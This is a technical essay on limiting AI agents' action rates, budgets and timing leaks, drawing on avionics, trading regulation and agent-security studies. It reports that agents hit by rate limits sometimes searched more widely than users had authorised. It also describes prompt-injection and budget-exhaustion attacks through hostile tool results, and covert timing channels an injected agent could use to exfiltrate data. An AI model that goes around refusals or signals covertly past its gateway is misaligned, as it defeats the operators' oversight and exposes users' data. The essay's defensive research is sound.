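Avionics has a closer counterpart to an action limit than the ARINC 653 schedule. Aircraft computers often communicate over AFDX, a version of Ethernet that Airbus developed and that became Part 7 of the ARINC 664 standard. Scarduelli, Bourdil and colleagues (2018), in *Time-accurate Middleware for the Virtualization of Communication Protocols*, explain how it limits each sender. Data travels in packets called frames, along "virtual links". A virtual link is a one-way connection from one sender to one or more receivers, and engineers give each link two limits:

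- a minimum gap between the starts of successive frames, which can be 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 milliseconds
- a maximum frame size, between 64 and 1,518 bytes

In part of an Airbus flight management system, the link from a pilot's keyboard has a gap of 32 milliseconds and a maximum frame of 75 bytes, so it can carry at most 75 / 0.032 ≈ 2,344 bytes a second. The link from the flight manager to a display has a gap of 8 milliseconds and a maximum frame of 625 bytes, which allows 33 times as much.

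*A Modeling Framework for Schedulability Analysis of Distributed Avionics Systems* (2018) shows how these links combine with ARINC 653 partitions. In its example, one partition sends a 306-byte message over a link with a maximum packet length of 200 bytes and a minimum gap of 8 milliseconds between packets. The message needs two packets, so the second leaves at least 8 milliseconds after the first, even if the partition has plenty of processor time.

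The sender's network hardware is responsible for spacing the frames. The first switch they reach checks the spacing independently, using a method called a token bucket. These tokens are permits to send and have nothing to do with a language model's tokens, so "credit" is a clearer word for them here. If S is the maximum frame size, G is the minimum gap and J is the longest delay that the sender may add, the switch works as follows:

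1. It adds credit to the link's account at a rate of S bytes per gap, until the account reaches S × (1 + J/G).
2. When a frame arrives, it checks whether the account holds at least S.
3. If so, it forwards the frame and subtracts S, even if the frame is smaller than that. If not, it discards the frame.

Several links share the sender's cable, so a frame may have to wait up to 0.5 milliseconds for its turn. If one frame leaves late and the next leaves on time, the gap between them is shorter than usual. The account can hold slightly more than one frame's worth of credit to allow for this, so the switch accepts any gap of at least G − J. For the keyboard link, that is 31.5 milliseconds if J is 0.5 milliseconds.

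A faulty sender that ignores the required spacing between its frames still can't change the account the switch keeps of its traffic. AFDX guarantees each link's bandwidth and maximum delay but not delivery, so an application that needs a discarded frame has to detect the loss and send the frame again.

Instructing an agent in its prompt to act slowly does not enforce a rate limit. The gateway has to block actions that exceed the limit, as a network switch drops traffic from a sender that exceeds its allotted rate.

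### Two limiters at the gateway

A gateway can use the same token bucket for actions. The bucket holds at most b credits and gains r credits per unit of time, and each action uses one. At the start of any interval of length t there are at most b credits, and at most rt more arrive before it ends, so

actions in any interval t ≤ b + rt

A resource-intensive request can also use several credits, as Guan (2026) notes in *Designing Scalable Rate Limiting Systems*. A gateway could apply this by deducting 1,000 credits for an email to 1,000 people.

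The other common limiter is a quota of N actions per period of length Π, with a counter that returns to zero when each period begins. This is simpler, but it allows bursts. An interval of length t can overlap as many as ⌈t/Π⌉ + 1 periods, so

actions in any interval t ≤ N × (⌈t/Π⌉ + 1)

If an operator wants no more than five emails a minute and sets a quota of 5 per minute, the agent can still send five at 12:00:59 and five more at 12:01:00, for a total of ten in about a second. The formula gives the same maximum for any interval of up to a minute: 5 × (1 + 1) = 10.

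A minimum gap between actions prevents the burst. If the gap is 12 seconds, ten actions take at least 9 × 12 = 108 seconds, wherever the boundary falls. Guan describes a third option, a rolling limit, which stores the time of each recent action and counts those in the last minute. The table compares limiters that all allow five actions a minute on average.

| Limiter | Most in 10 seconds | Most in 1 minute | Most in 1 hour |
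|---|---|---|---|
| Quota of 5 per clock minute | 10 | 10 | 305 |
| Bucket of 5 credits, refilled at 5 a minute | 5 | 10 | 305 |
| Rolling limit of 5 in any minute | 5 | 5 | 300 |
| Minimum gap of 12 seconds | 1 | 6 | 301 |

The last row allows six actions in a minute because they can fall at 0, 12, 24, 36, 48 and 60 seconds. A bucket that holds one credit gives the same result, and the AFDX switch's account works in nearly the same way.

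The choice hardly matters over an hour, but over ten seconds it changes the limit by a factor of ten. A strict 12-second gap also slows harmless bursts, since sending five meeting invitations takes 48 seconds. Guan's design combines a rolling limit with a minimum gap, which could be much shorter than 12 seconds. A rolling limit of 100 requests needs about 800 bytes of memory per user, compared with 16 for a bucket. That is 800 megabytes for a million users, but less than one megabyte for a company with 1,000 agents.

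As with shared budgets, the gateway has to check and count each action in a single step. *OpenPort Protocol* (2026), a proposed specification for agents' access to tools, also requires the check to happen before any of the tool's code runs. A refused request must not leave a draft or any other side effect. The specification recommends a separate limit for each tool, with lower limits for operations that use more resources.

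When the gateway refuses an excess action, the agent can reconsider it. If the gateway instead queued excess actions and ran five a minute, the last of 100 would run about 20 minutes later, when the agent's reason for it may no longer apply.

### Actions that take a long time or may have failed

These formulas count an action only when it starts, so they don't limit how many run at once. If an action can start every 12 seconds and each takes two minutes, up to ten can be in progress at the same time. Guan describes a separate limiter that caps the number of concurrent operations.

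Long actions can also run past their allotted time. To prevent this, the gateway should use the same kind of forbidden zone that protects GPU windows and not start an action that may not finish in time. If an agent may change a database only between 2:00 and 3:00, and a change can take 20 minutes, the gateway should refuse new changes after 2:40.

*Bounded Autonomy* (2026) describes a gateway with realistic limits. The gateway allows each task 100 model calls and 400 tool calls, stops any tool after 120 seconds, and ends the task after 2,100 seconds. A gateway with these settings would have to refuse to start tools after 1,980 seconds to ensure that the final deadline doesn't cut any off. If tools run one after another and each takes the full 120 seconds, the deadline leaves time for only 17 of the 400 permitted calls.

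When a tool reaches its time limit, the gateway often can't determine whether the action was completed. Suppose it sends a payment request to a bank and receives no reply within 120 seconds. The request may never have arrived, the bank may still be processing it, or the payment may have gone through and the reply been lost. Sending the request again could pay the supplier twice.

The usual remedy is to give each intended action a unique number and send the same number with every retry. A service that supports this detects the repeat and returns the original result without acting again. If the service doesn't support it, the gateway should look up the payment before retrying, and count it as made in the meantime. An agent's model may also write a new request for the same payment with slightly different wording. The gateway then has to compare details such as the recipient and the amount, and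 ask a person when two requests look like duplicates.

Delaying an action's effect is safer still. A gateway can keep outgoing emails for ten minutes before sending them, or move files to a recycling folder instead of deleting them. The agent continues at full speed, and anyone who notices a mistake in time can cancel the action. With a 12-second gap between emails and a ten-minute delay, at most 51 emails are waiting at any moment, and a person can still stop all of them. This doesn't work for actions that must take effect at once, or for agents that need the recipient's answer before they can continue.

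### Order throttles in algorithmic trading

Some financial firms already have to limit how often their software acts. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires investment firms that trade by algorithm to apply automatic checks before an order reaches an exchange. One check limits the number of messages that submit, change or cancel orders, and others limit the value and size of each order.

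The regulation also requires a throttle on repeated executions. After a set number of repetitions, the trading system must switch itself off until a designated member of staff switches it back on. FIA Asia (2015), a futures industry body, defined such a limit as the number of times a strategy or identical order can be filled and re-enter the market without human intervention. With a limit of 20, for example, a faulty program that keeps buying and selling the same shares stops after 20 rounds.

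Exchanges apply a second limit that the trader doesn't control. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires trading venues to limit how many orders each member can send per second. This resembles AFDX, where the sender spaces its own frames and the switch checks them.

Neither rule sets numbers for these limits. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), non-binding guidance from the EU's markets regulator, explains how firms should set and enforce their own. It calls the mandatory limits "hard blocks". A trader must not be able to override one, even with someone else's consent, without a thorough review involving the risk and compliance departments. Firms may add "soft blocks" at lower levels, which warn the trader first.

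Trading software often splits a large order into many small ones, each of which may pass the checks even if the total is too large. ESMA therefore expects firms to check the original order, each small order and their running total, partly to catch a program stuck in a loop. A gateway should likewise add up an agent's payments, since an agent that cannot make one payment of $1,000 might make ten of $100.

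There is little public evidence of how well the throttles work. ESMA tells firms to record how often each control triggers, but its briefing contains no such figures. The briefing draws on a 2024 review that followed a 2022 flash crash in Nordic markets. Most firms in the review had built the controls into their trading, but applied them in different ways and "not always" robustly. Global Trading's *FCA flags gaps in algo governance, testing and surveillance* reports that the UK regulator also found material weaknesses in testing and oversight when it examined ten trading firms. The throttles are much more useful as a design model for agents than as proof that such limits prevent losses.

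### Tests of action limits on agents

The most informative measurements come from *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026), which points out that ordinary permission systems check each action separately. A malicious line in a log file could therefore cause an agent to restart a service so often that it stays offline, even though the agent has permission for each restart.

RATION adds limits on totals. Some come from the user's request, such as "at most 3 emails", and others from earlier runs of similar tasks. For each type of task, RATION records how many tool calls and tokens the agent normally needs and how often it changes data or contacts outsiders. It then sets a threshold for each of these counts that 95% of past runs stayed below. If a tool call would exceed a threshold, RATION holds it and prompts the agent to reconsider.

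Du and colleagues tested this against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. They switched on the controls one at a time in two sets of simulated tasks, AgentDyn and the telecom part of DTap. For each set, the table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded and of tasks the agent completed under attack.

| Controls in use | AgentDyn: attacks | AgentDyn: tasks | DTap telecom: attacks | DTap telecom: tasks |
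|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.7% | 55.1% | 42.3% | 80.6% |
| Limits on single actions, from the request | 22.4% | 59.4% | 17.2% | 79.3% |
| The same, plus totals from the request | 9.1% | 63.0% | 14.7% | 78.5% |
| The same, plus a list of permitted tools | 5.9% | 63.6% | 6.4% | 77.0% |
| The same, plus thresholds from past runs | 1.4% | 57.3% | 6.4% | 79.2% |

Most of the protection came from checking single actions, though limits on totals also clearly helped on AgentDyn. Thresholds for these totals, set from past runs, stopped most of the attacks that remained on AgentDyn but none on the telecom tasks, where a successful attack presumably needed no more actions than normal work. The exact thresholds mattered little, since setting them at the highest value in any past run left 1.0% of AgentDyn attacks successful, about the same as the stricter setting.

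RATION multiplies a threshold by 1.5 each time it intervenes, so a threshold of 10 calls rises to about 76 after five interventions. The thresholds are therefore not hard limits, and an agent that persists can continue unless it breaks one of the fixed rules. RATION also limits only the totals over a task and does not limit the rate, so an agent could use its whole allowance in a few seconds.

Rate limits can also lead an agent to act unsafely. In another test, a website refused the agent's requests because it had sent too many. The agent then did something unsafe, such as searching more widely than the user had authorised, in 11.1% of runs without RATION and in none with it. The percentages may come from as few as 18 runs, but the risk is plausible because agents often look for another route when refused. A gateway's refusal should include the time when the agent may try again, and the gateway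 has to block the other routes.

Checking an agent's actions takes very little time. In *AgentWall*, Aravind (2026) tested a program that sits between an agent and its tools and can allow an action, refuse it or ask the user. Decisions took 0.198 milliseconds on average and 0.745 at most. The program gave the expected answer in 13 of 14 tests, including those of its rate limit. The test was small, and a script made the calls instead of an agent, so it doesn't show how an agent would respond to the limits.

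### Whether slower action gives people time to step in

Du and colleagues observe that traditional access controls assume people act at a fairly limited rate. Someone who begins deleting the wrong files by hand may notice, or a colleague may, before many are gone. An agent can delete them all in a second. Slowing it down restores some of that protection, and the token bucket formula shows how much. If it takes a time T to notice a problem and stop the agent, the agent can take at most

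b + rT

actions in the meantime. Summer Yue spent about three minutes trying to stop the agent that was deleting her emails, and reportedly lost hundreds of them. With a 12-second gap between deletions, the agent could have deleted at most 1 + 5 × 3 = 16 in three minutes, provided that the gateway counted every email and not every command.

Yue was watching, but if an agent goes wrong at midnight and nobody looks until 8 a.m., the same limit allows 2,401 deletions. In trading, the EU regulation requires staff to monitor the software in real time and alerts to appear within five seconds, but someone still has to understand the alert and respond.

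People also can't check actions as fast as even a slow agent takes them. If a careful check takes 30 seconds, one person can check 120 actions an hour, but an agent that acts five times a minute takes 300. With 20 such agents, the reviewer could check only one action in 50. For one person to check everything, each agent could take only six actions an hour, and at that rate many tasks would be quicker to do by hand.

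Delay can also do harm. Guan notes that rate limits suit requests that can wait without changing the outcome, but work poorly for live events. An agent moving customers off a failing server should not have to pause for 12 seconds between customers. A limit also should not stop it halfway through a set of changes that only work together.

A rate limit alone probably gives people useful time only when something alerts them quickly and they can still stop or undo what the agent has done. The trading throttle is more dependable for agents that run unattended. It stops the agent after a fixed number of actions until a person steps in, so the number of actions doesn't depend on how quickly anyone reacts. However, an agent that is working correctly may sit idle overnight.

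No limit on frequency helps if the first action does the damage. An agent that may make one payment a day can still empty an account with it. AFDX and the trading rules both limit size as well as frequency, and a gateway can do the same. If each payment is at most s, the total in any interval is at most

s × (b + rt)

With a cap of $100 and a 12-second gap, an agent can spend no more than $5,100 in ten minutes.

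Many harmful actions have no such size. Publishing a password or sending a confidential file to the wrong person takes one short message, so the gateway has to check its content. Simple rules do this imperfectly. AgentWall failed only one test, in which it should have prompted the user about a command to delete a temporary folder. It refused the command instead, because it began with the same characters as one that deletes the entire disk. That mistake was harmless, but too narrow a rule would let a dangerous command through. For actions that nobody can undo, such as large payments and permanent deletions, it is safer to require a person's approval every time, however rarely the agent attempts them.

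## Deliberate exhaustion and information leaked through timing

An attacker may try to make an agent run out of budget. Isolation protects the other agents from this but not the target. If eight agents each have an eighth of a processor core and an attacker keeps one of them busy, the other seven still get their shares, but the targeted agent's share goes to the attacker's work. A gateway that reserves the cost of each call will keep that agent from overspending, but it will then refuse the calls that the agent's real task needs, leaving the task unfinished.

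### How hostile tool results run up costs

The attacker doesn't need access to the agent's machine. *Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) studies attackers who control only the output of a tool, such as a document service that the operator connected earlier and still trusts. The tool can return far more text than necessary, or always indicate that there is another page to fetch. *Bounded Autonomy*, the gateway design with the 2,100-second deadline, also considers tools that report false errors so that the agent keeps retrying.

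A long result costs money repeatedly, because the agent sends the whole conversation back with every model call. If the first prompt has P tokens, each tool result has T tokens and the agent makes N model calls, then

total input = N × P + (N × (N − 1) / 2) × T

An agent that starts with a 2,000-token prompt and receives 500-token results sends 135,000 tokens in total over 20 calls. If an attacker lengthens the results to 5,000 tokens, the total rises to 990,000. If the agent also makes 40 calls instead of 20, the total reaches almost 4 million, or 29 times the original.

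Zhang and colleagues saw this pattern in a small test. When a tool added 400 tokens of padding to only its first result, each of the next three calls contained 404 to 407 more tokens than in a run without padding. When it padded every result, the excess grew from 404 to 812 to 1,214 tokens.

In Zhang and colleagues' larger experiments, 69 attacked sessions cost $0.82 on average and $3.40 at most, while the most expensive of nine honest sessions cost $0.025. In the worst case, the total input was 14,293 times the size of the first prompt, but that ratio depends heavily on how short the first prompt is. They also cite attacks by other researchers that increased output tokens up to 658-fold, total tokens up to 142-fold, and token use in the agent OpenClaw 6- to 7-fold. These studies used different measures and settings, so the figures don't show which attack is worst.

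Most of the extra cost seems to come from keeping the agent working longer. When Zhang and colleagues compared sessions of exactly four rounds, two kinds of attack raised the cost by 19% to 31%, and a third, which starts with small results, did not raise it noticeably.

### Four checks before the next model call

Zhang and colleagues put their defence in the host, the program that runs the agent's loop and assembles its prompts. Before each model call, the host checks four things. At the middle of three settings, it stops the agent if any of these limits is exceeded:

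- **Prompt size:** 20,000 tokens in one round or 50,000 in the session
- **Growth since the last round:** 10,000 tokens, or three times the first prompt if that is more than 2,000 tokens
- **Tool use:** five rounds in a row, three calls in one round or 15 calls in total
- **Cost:** $0.10 in total

The checks stopped all 41 recorded attacks at every setting, usually because of the growth limit. Recorded attacks can't adapt to a defence, so Zhang and colleagues also constructed seven sessions, most of them designed to stay under the growth limit. The other checks stopped those, at a cost of at most $0.105. The total went slightly over $0.10 because the host adds each call's cost after the call instead of reserving it beforehand.

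Some checks interrupted honest tasks more often than others. The growth limit wrongly stopped only 2 of 1,050 honest runs, but the limit of five tool rounds interrupted all 60 honest workflows of 8 to 12 steps. Zhang and colleagues then applied the tool limit only when the conversation was growing suspiciously. After this change, the tool limit interrupted none of the 60 workflows, although the cost limit still stopped seven.

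In another test, the agent finished 13 of 24 tasks on a fixed budget of $0.10 and stopped one milestone short of the required ten on nine of the other 11. It finished 22 tasks when the budget could rise to $0.16 as the host confirmed progress. Zhang and colleagues point out that this doesn't prove the value of checking progress, because the agent also had more money to spend.

The host can also shorten old tool results. In a test of 12 tasks that needed earlier results, only 2 succeeded when those results were deleted, but 10 or 11 succeeded, depending on the model provider, when they were replaced with short summaries of facts. Few tools limit the damage themselves. Zhang and colleagues examined 95 public repositories containing code for servers and connections that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking agents to tools. Only 17 contained any of the four kinds of check,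 and only one limited cost.

### Budgets that an agent cannot renew

An attacker can also exploit a system that gives an agent a new budget whenever it retries or restarts. *Bounded Autonomy* prevents this by giving each part of a task a single budget:

1. The host divides the task into a fixed graph of subtasks, showing which must finish before others can begin. The agent can change its plan within a subtask but cannot add subtasks.
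2. When a subtask first becomes active, the host gives it one token budget, based on how much honest runs needed and on the size of its first request. Retrying, restarting or renaming the subtask doesn't renew the budget.
3. The host checks a trusted record, such as an order database, to confirm that a subtask is complete. It doesn't accept the agent's word or a tool's.
4. If a subtask runs out of budget or gets stuck, the host may try to recover it using a separate pool, which holds 10% of the task's tokens. The pool never refills, and the whole task gets at most three recovery attempts.

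The next table compares this design with an agent that had the same task graph but none of the budgets or other controls. Both used Qwen3.8-Flash on 127 customer-service and similar tasks. For each attack, the table shows the strongest version tested.

| Attack | Tokens per task, no controls | Tokens per task, with controls | Change in tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 179,400 | 179,800 | None (76% in both cases) |
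| Padding that stays in the conversation | 274,700 | 212,800 | 14 points lower |
| One very large tool result | 912,800 | About 211,000 | 3 points lower |
| False errors | 218,300 | 207,200 | 5 points higher |

The controls did little harm overall to tasks that were not under attack, although completion fell by five points in the retail tasks and token use rose by 9% in the telecom tasks. During attacks, the controls were much better at limiting spending than at keeping tasks on track. Across all strengths of each attack, the agent with controls completed 55% to 64% of its tasks, compared with 76% without an attack. When the recovery pool was removed, it completed only 21% to 31% under attack, so much of the design's value comes from the pool.

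The guarantee assumes that the attacker has not compromised the host, the gateway or the systems that count tokens and confirm progress. It also requires tasks that the operator can divide up and check in advance, so it suits refunds and flight changes better than open-ended research or programming.

### Why avionics offers less guidance here

Avionics partitioning mainly guards against accidental faults. Engineers certify the programs in the partitions, and even the least critical program comes from a known supplier. Each partition gets its time window again in every major frame. Refilling an agent's budget in the same way would let the agent continue, but would also give an attacker who is trying to exhaust that budget more to waste.

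Manufacturers traditionally used one kind of partitioning system for safety and another for security, according to *Refinement-based Specification and Security Analysis of Separation Kernels* (Zhao, Sanán and colleagues, 2017). Zhao and colleagues examined ARINC 653 on the assumption that every program in every partition is malicious, and found six flaws in the standard or in possible implementations of it. For example, the version of the standard they studied did not require the operating system to check that a process belongs to the partition trying to stop it. A malicious program could guess the number of a process in another partition and stop it, even while the processor schedule was working perfectly. The version of VxWorks 653 they reviewed, a commercial avionics system, had the same flaw.

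An operator who runs agents in such partitions should therefore look for evidence that the system resists hostile programs, since safety certification alone doesn't show this.

### What idle time reveals

An agent whose resource use is limited can still learn about its neighbours by measuring time. If a partition can use its neighbour's idle time, it can infer from its own faster progress that the neighbour had little work. Zhao and colleagues found this leak in optional scheduling modes of two avionics systems, VxWorks 653 and XtratuM. These modes let the partitions' activity influence which partition runs next. The standard ARINC 653 schedule does not have this leak because its windows are fixed.

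Two programs that cooperate can turn this into a hidden line of communication, known as a covert channel. The sender stays busy to signal a one and idle to signal a zero. *An Information Theoretic Study of Timing Side Channels in Two-user Schedulers* (2013) cites a proof that when programs simply take turns, such a channel can carry at most

log₂((1 + √5) / 2) ≈ 0.69 bits per turn

With turns of 10 milliseconds, that is 69 bits a second, enough to send a 256-bit encryption key in under four seconds. An agent that has picked up malicious instructions could in principle send data this way even if the gateway blocks all its messages.

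In a side channel, the victim leaks information through its normal work, without cooperating. *A Novel Side-Channel in Real-Time Schedulers* (2018) shows that a low-priority task can predict when critical tasks will run while staying within its own time budget. Caps that let agents use each other's idle time are therefore reasonable for one company's coding agents, but riskier for agents whose owners don't trust each other.

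### What caches reveal

Fixed windows hide how long another program ran, but that program also changes what is in the processor's caches. A program can fill a cache with its own data, wait for its next window and measure how long the data takes to read. Slow reads show which parts of the cache the other program used.

Ge, Chothia and colleagues (2018), in *Time Protection*, measured these leaks on seL4, the small kernel with mathematical proofs about its code. Even when two programs had separate areas of the larger caches, the kernel's own code, which both used, carried 395 bits a second between them. Ge and colleagues changed the kernel in five ways:

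- It empties the core's small caches whenever it switches partitions.
- It divides the larger caches between partitions.
- Each partition gets its own copy of the kernel.
- It holds back interrupts that belong to other partitions.
- It makes every switch take the same time.

The last step is necessary because emptying a cache takes longer if the previous program changed a lot of data. On an Arm chip, this delay alone revealed about 1.4 bits per measurement.

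These changes closed most of the channels. On an Intel chip, the leak through the fastest data cache fell from about 4 bits per measurement to less than a thousandth of a bit. The leak through the second-level cache fell from 2.7 bits to 0.05. The remaining leak apparently came from the prefetcher, hardware that loads data before a program needs it. With 10-millisecond windows, the test programs ran between 5.5% slower and 5.8% faster. Some ran faster because the neighbouring program could no longer push their data out of the cache.

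Programs running at the same time on different cores can still signal to each other through the memory bus. Ge and colleagues did not address this channel because current hardware probably could not prevent it, though they knew of no practical bus attack that worked without cooperation between the programs.

seL4's original security proofs did not cover any of these leaks, because, as *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) explains, they had no concept of time. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023) added a mathematical description of time protection that can connect to those proofs, but reports that the hardware of the time could not close every channel.

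### Leaks between users of a model server

A model server can save work by keeping the KV cache of an earlier prompt and reusing it when a new prompt begins with the same text. Servers usually look up the cache by the text alone. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) points out that one user's request can then reuse work done for another. The second user's answer starts sooner, so that user can infer that somebody recently sent the same text.

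*Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025) detected prompt caching at 8 of 17 providers, and 7 of those 8 shared the cache among all users. *Where the Savings Go* (Sun and Xiao, 2026) reports that commercial providers now separate caches by organisation, workspace or account. But resellers and applications often serve many people through one account, and those people may still share a cache.

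Sun and Xiao show that delaying answers that benefited from the cache isn't a sufficient defence, because a work-conserving server immediately gives the time it saved to the requests waiting in the queue. When a test server skipped 1,024 tokens of stored text, each of the 16 requests behind it finished 68 to 69 milliseconds earlier. An attacker can send those queued requests and time them instead. With the server at up to half of its capacity, one attempt was enough to tell whether a text of 256 tokens or more was in the cache. The attacker answered "yes" at least 98 percentage points more often when the text was there than when it wasn't. The attacker has to guess the text first.

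Each defence gives up some of the speed that caching provides:

| Defence | What it costs | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Separate caches | Users no longer benefit from each other's stored text | Users inside one group can still learn about each other |
| Delaying only the answers that used the cache | Those answers lose their speed advantage | Requests behind them still finish early |
| Random delays for every answer | 0.15 to 4.9 seconds on average, depending on the attack | A small leak remains even then |
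| Steps of fixed length | Users gain no speed from each other's text, and every step needs a safety margin | Small timing errors can still leak |

Yan and Zhang (2026), in *Mirage*, found that separating caches raised the median time to the first token by about 45% for a 14-billion-parameter model at moderate load. Their alternative keeps the shared cache and delays answers only after someone has tried many different continuations of the same sensitive text. It achieved up to 1.6 times the throughput of separate caches and reduced the success rate of three known attacks to roughly that of guessing. Sun and Xiao did not test Mirage, but it probably doesn't stop their attack, which needs only one attempt and doesn't depend on the delayed answer.

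Fixed-length steps work much like ARINC 653 windows. The server skips calculations whose results it has stored, but waits as long as the full calculation would have taken. The GPU is idle during the wait, which may reduce the provider's energy use but doesn't speed up anyone's answer. The length of the wait has to be very exact. In one test, a 5% safety margin made steps 2.3% longer and left no measurable leak, but a repeat found leaks at margins of 3%, 5% and 7%.

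Sun and Xiao prove that this loss is unavoidable. Any speedup a user gets from other people's text reveals something about that text, so preventing all leakage also removes the speedup. Idle processor time involves the same tradeoff between speed and leakage.

Protecting the data itself doesn't solve the problem either. *Here is a GIFT* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that stops a faulty model server from mixing up users' data. The system reduces throughput by 4% to 10.7% and doesn't cover timing leaks or attacks that exhaust the server.

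Sun and Xiao recommend a separate cache for each group of users who trust one another. The widely used server vLLM already accepts a key with each request and reuses cache entries only between requests with the same key. An operator of such a server could have the gateway add the key, so that only agents working for the same customer share a cache.
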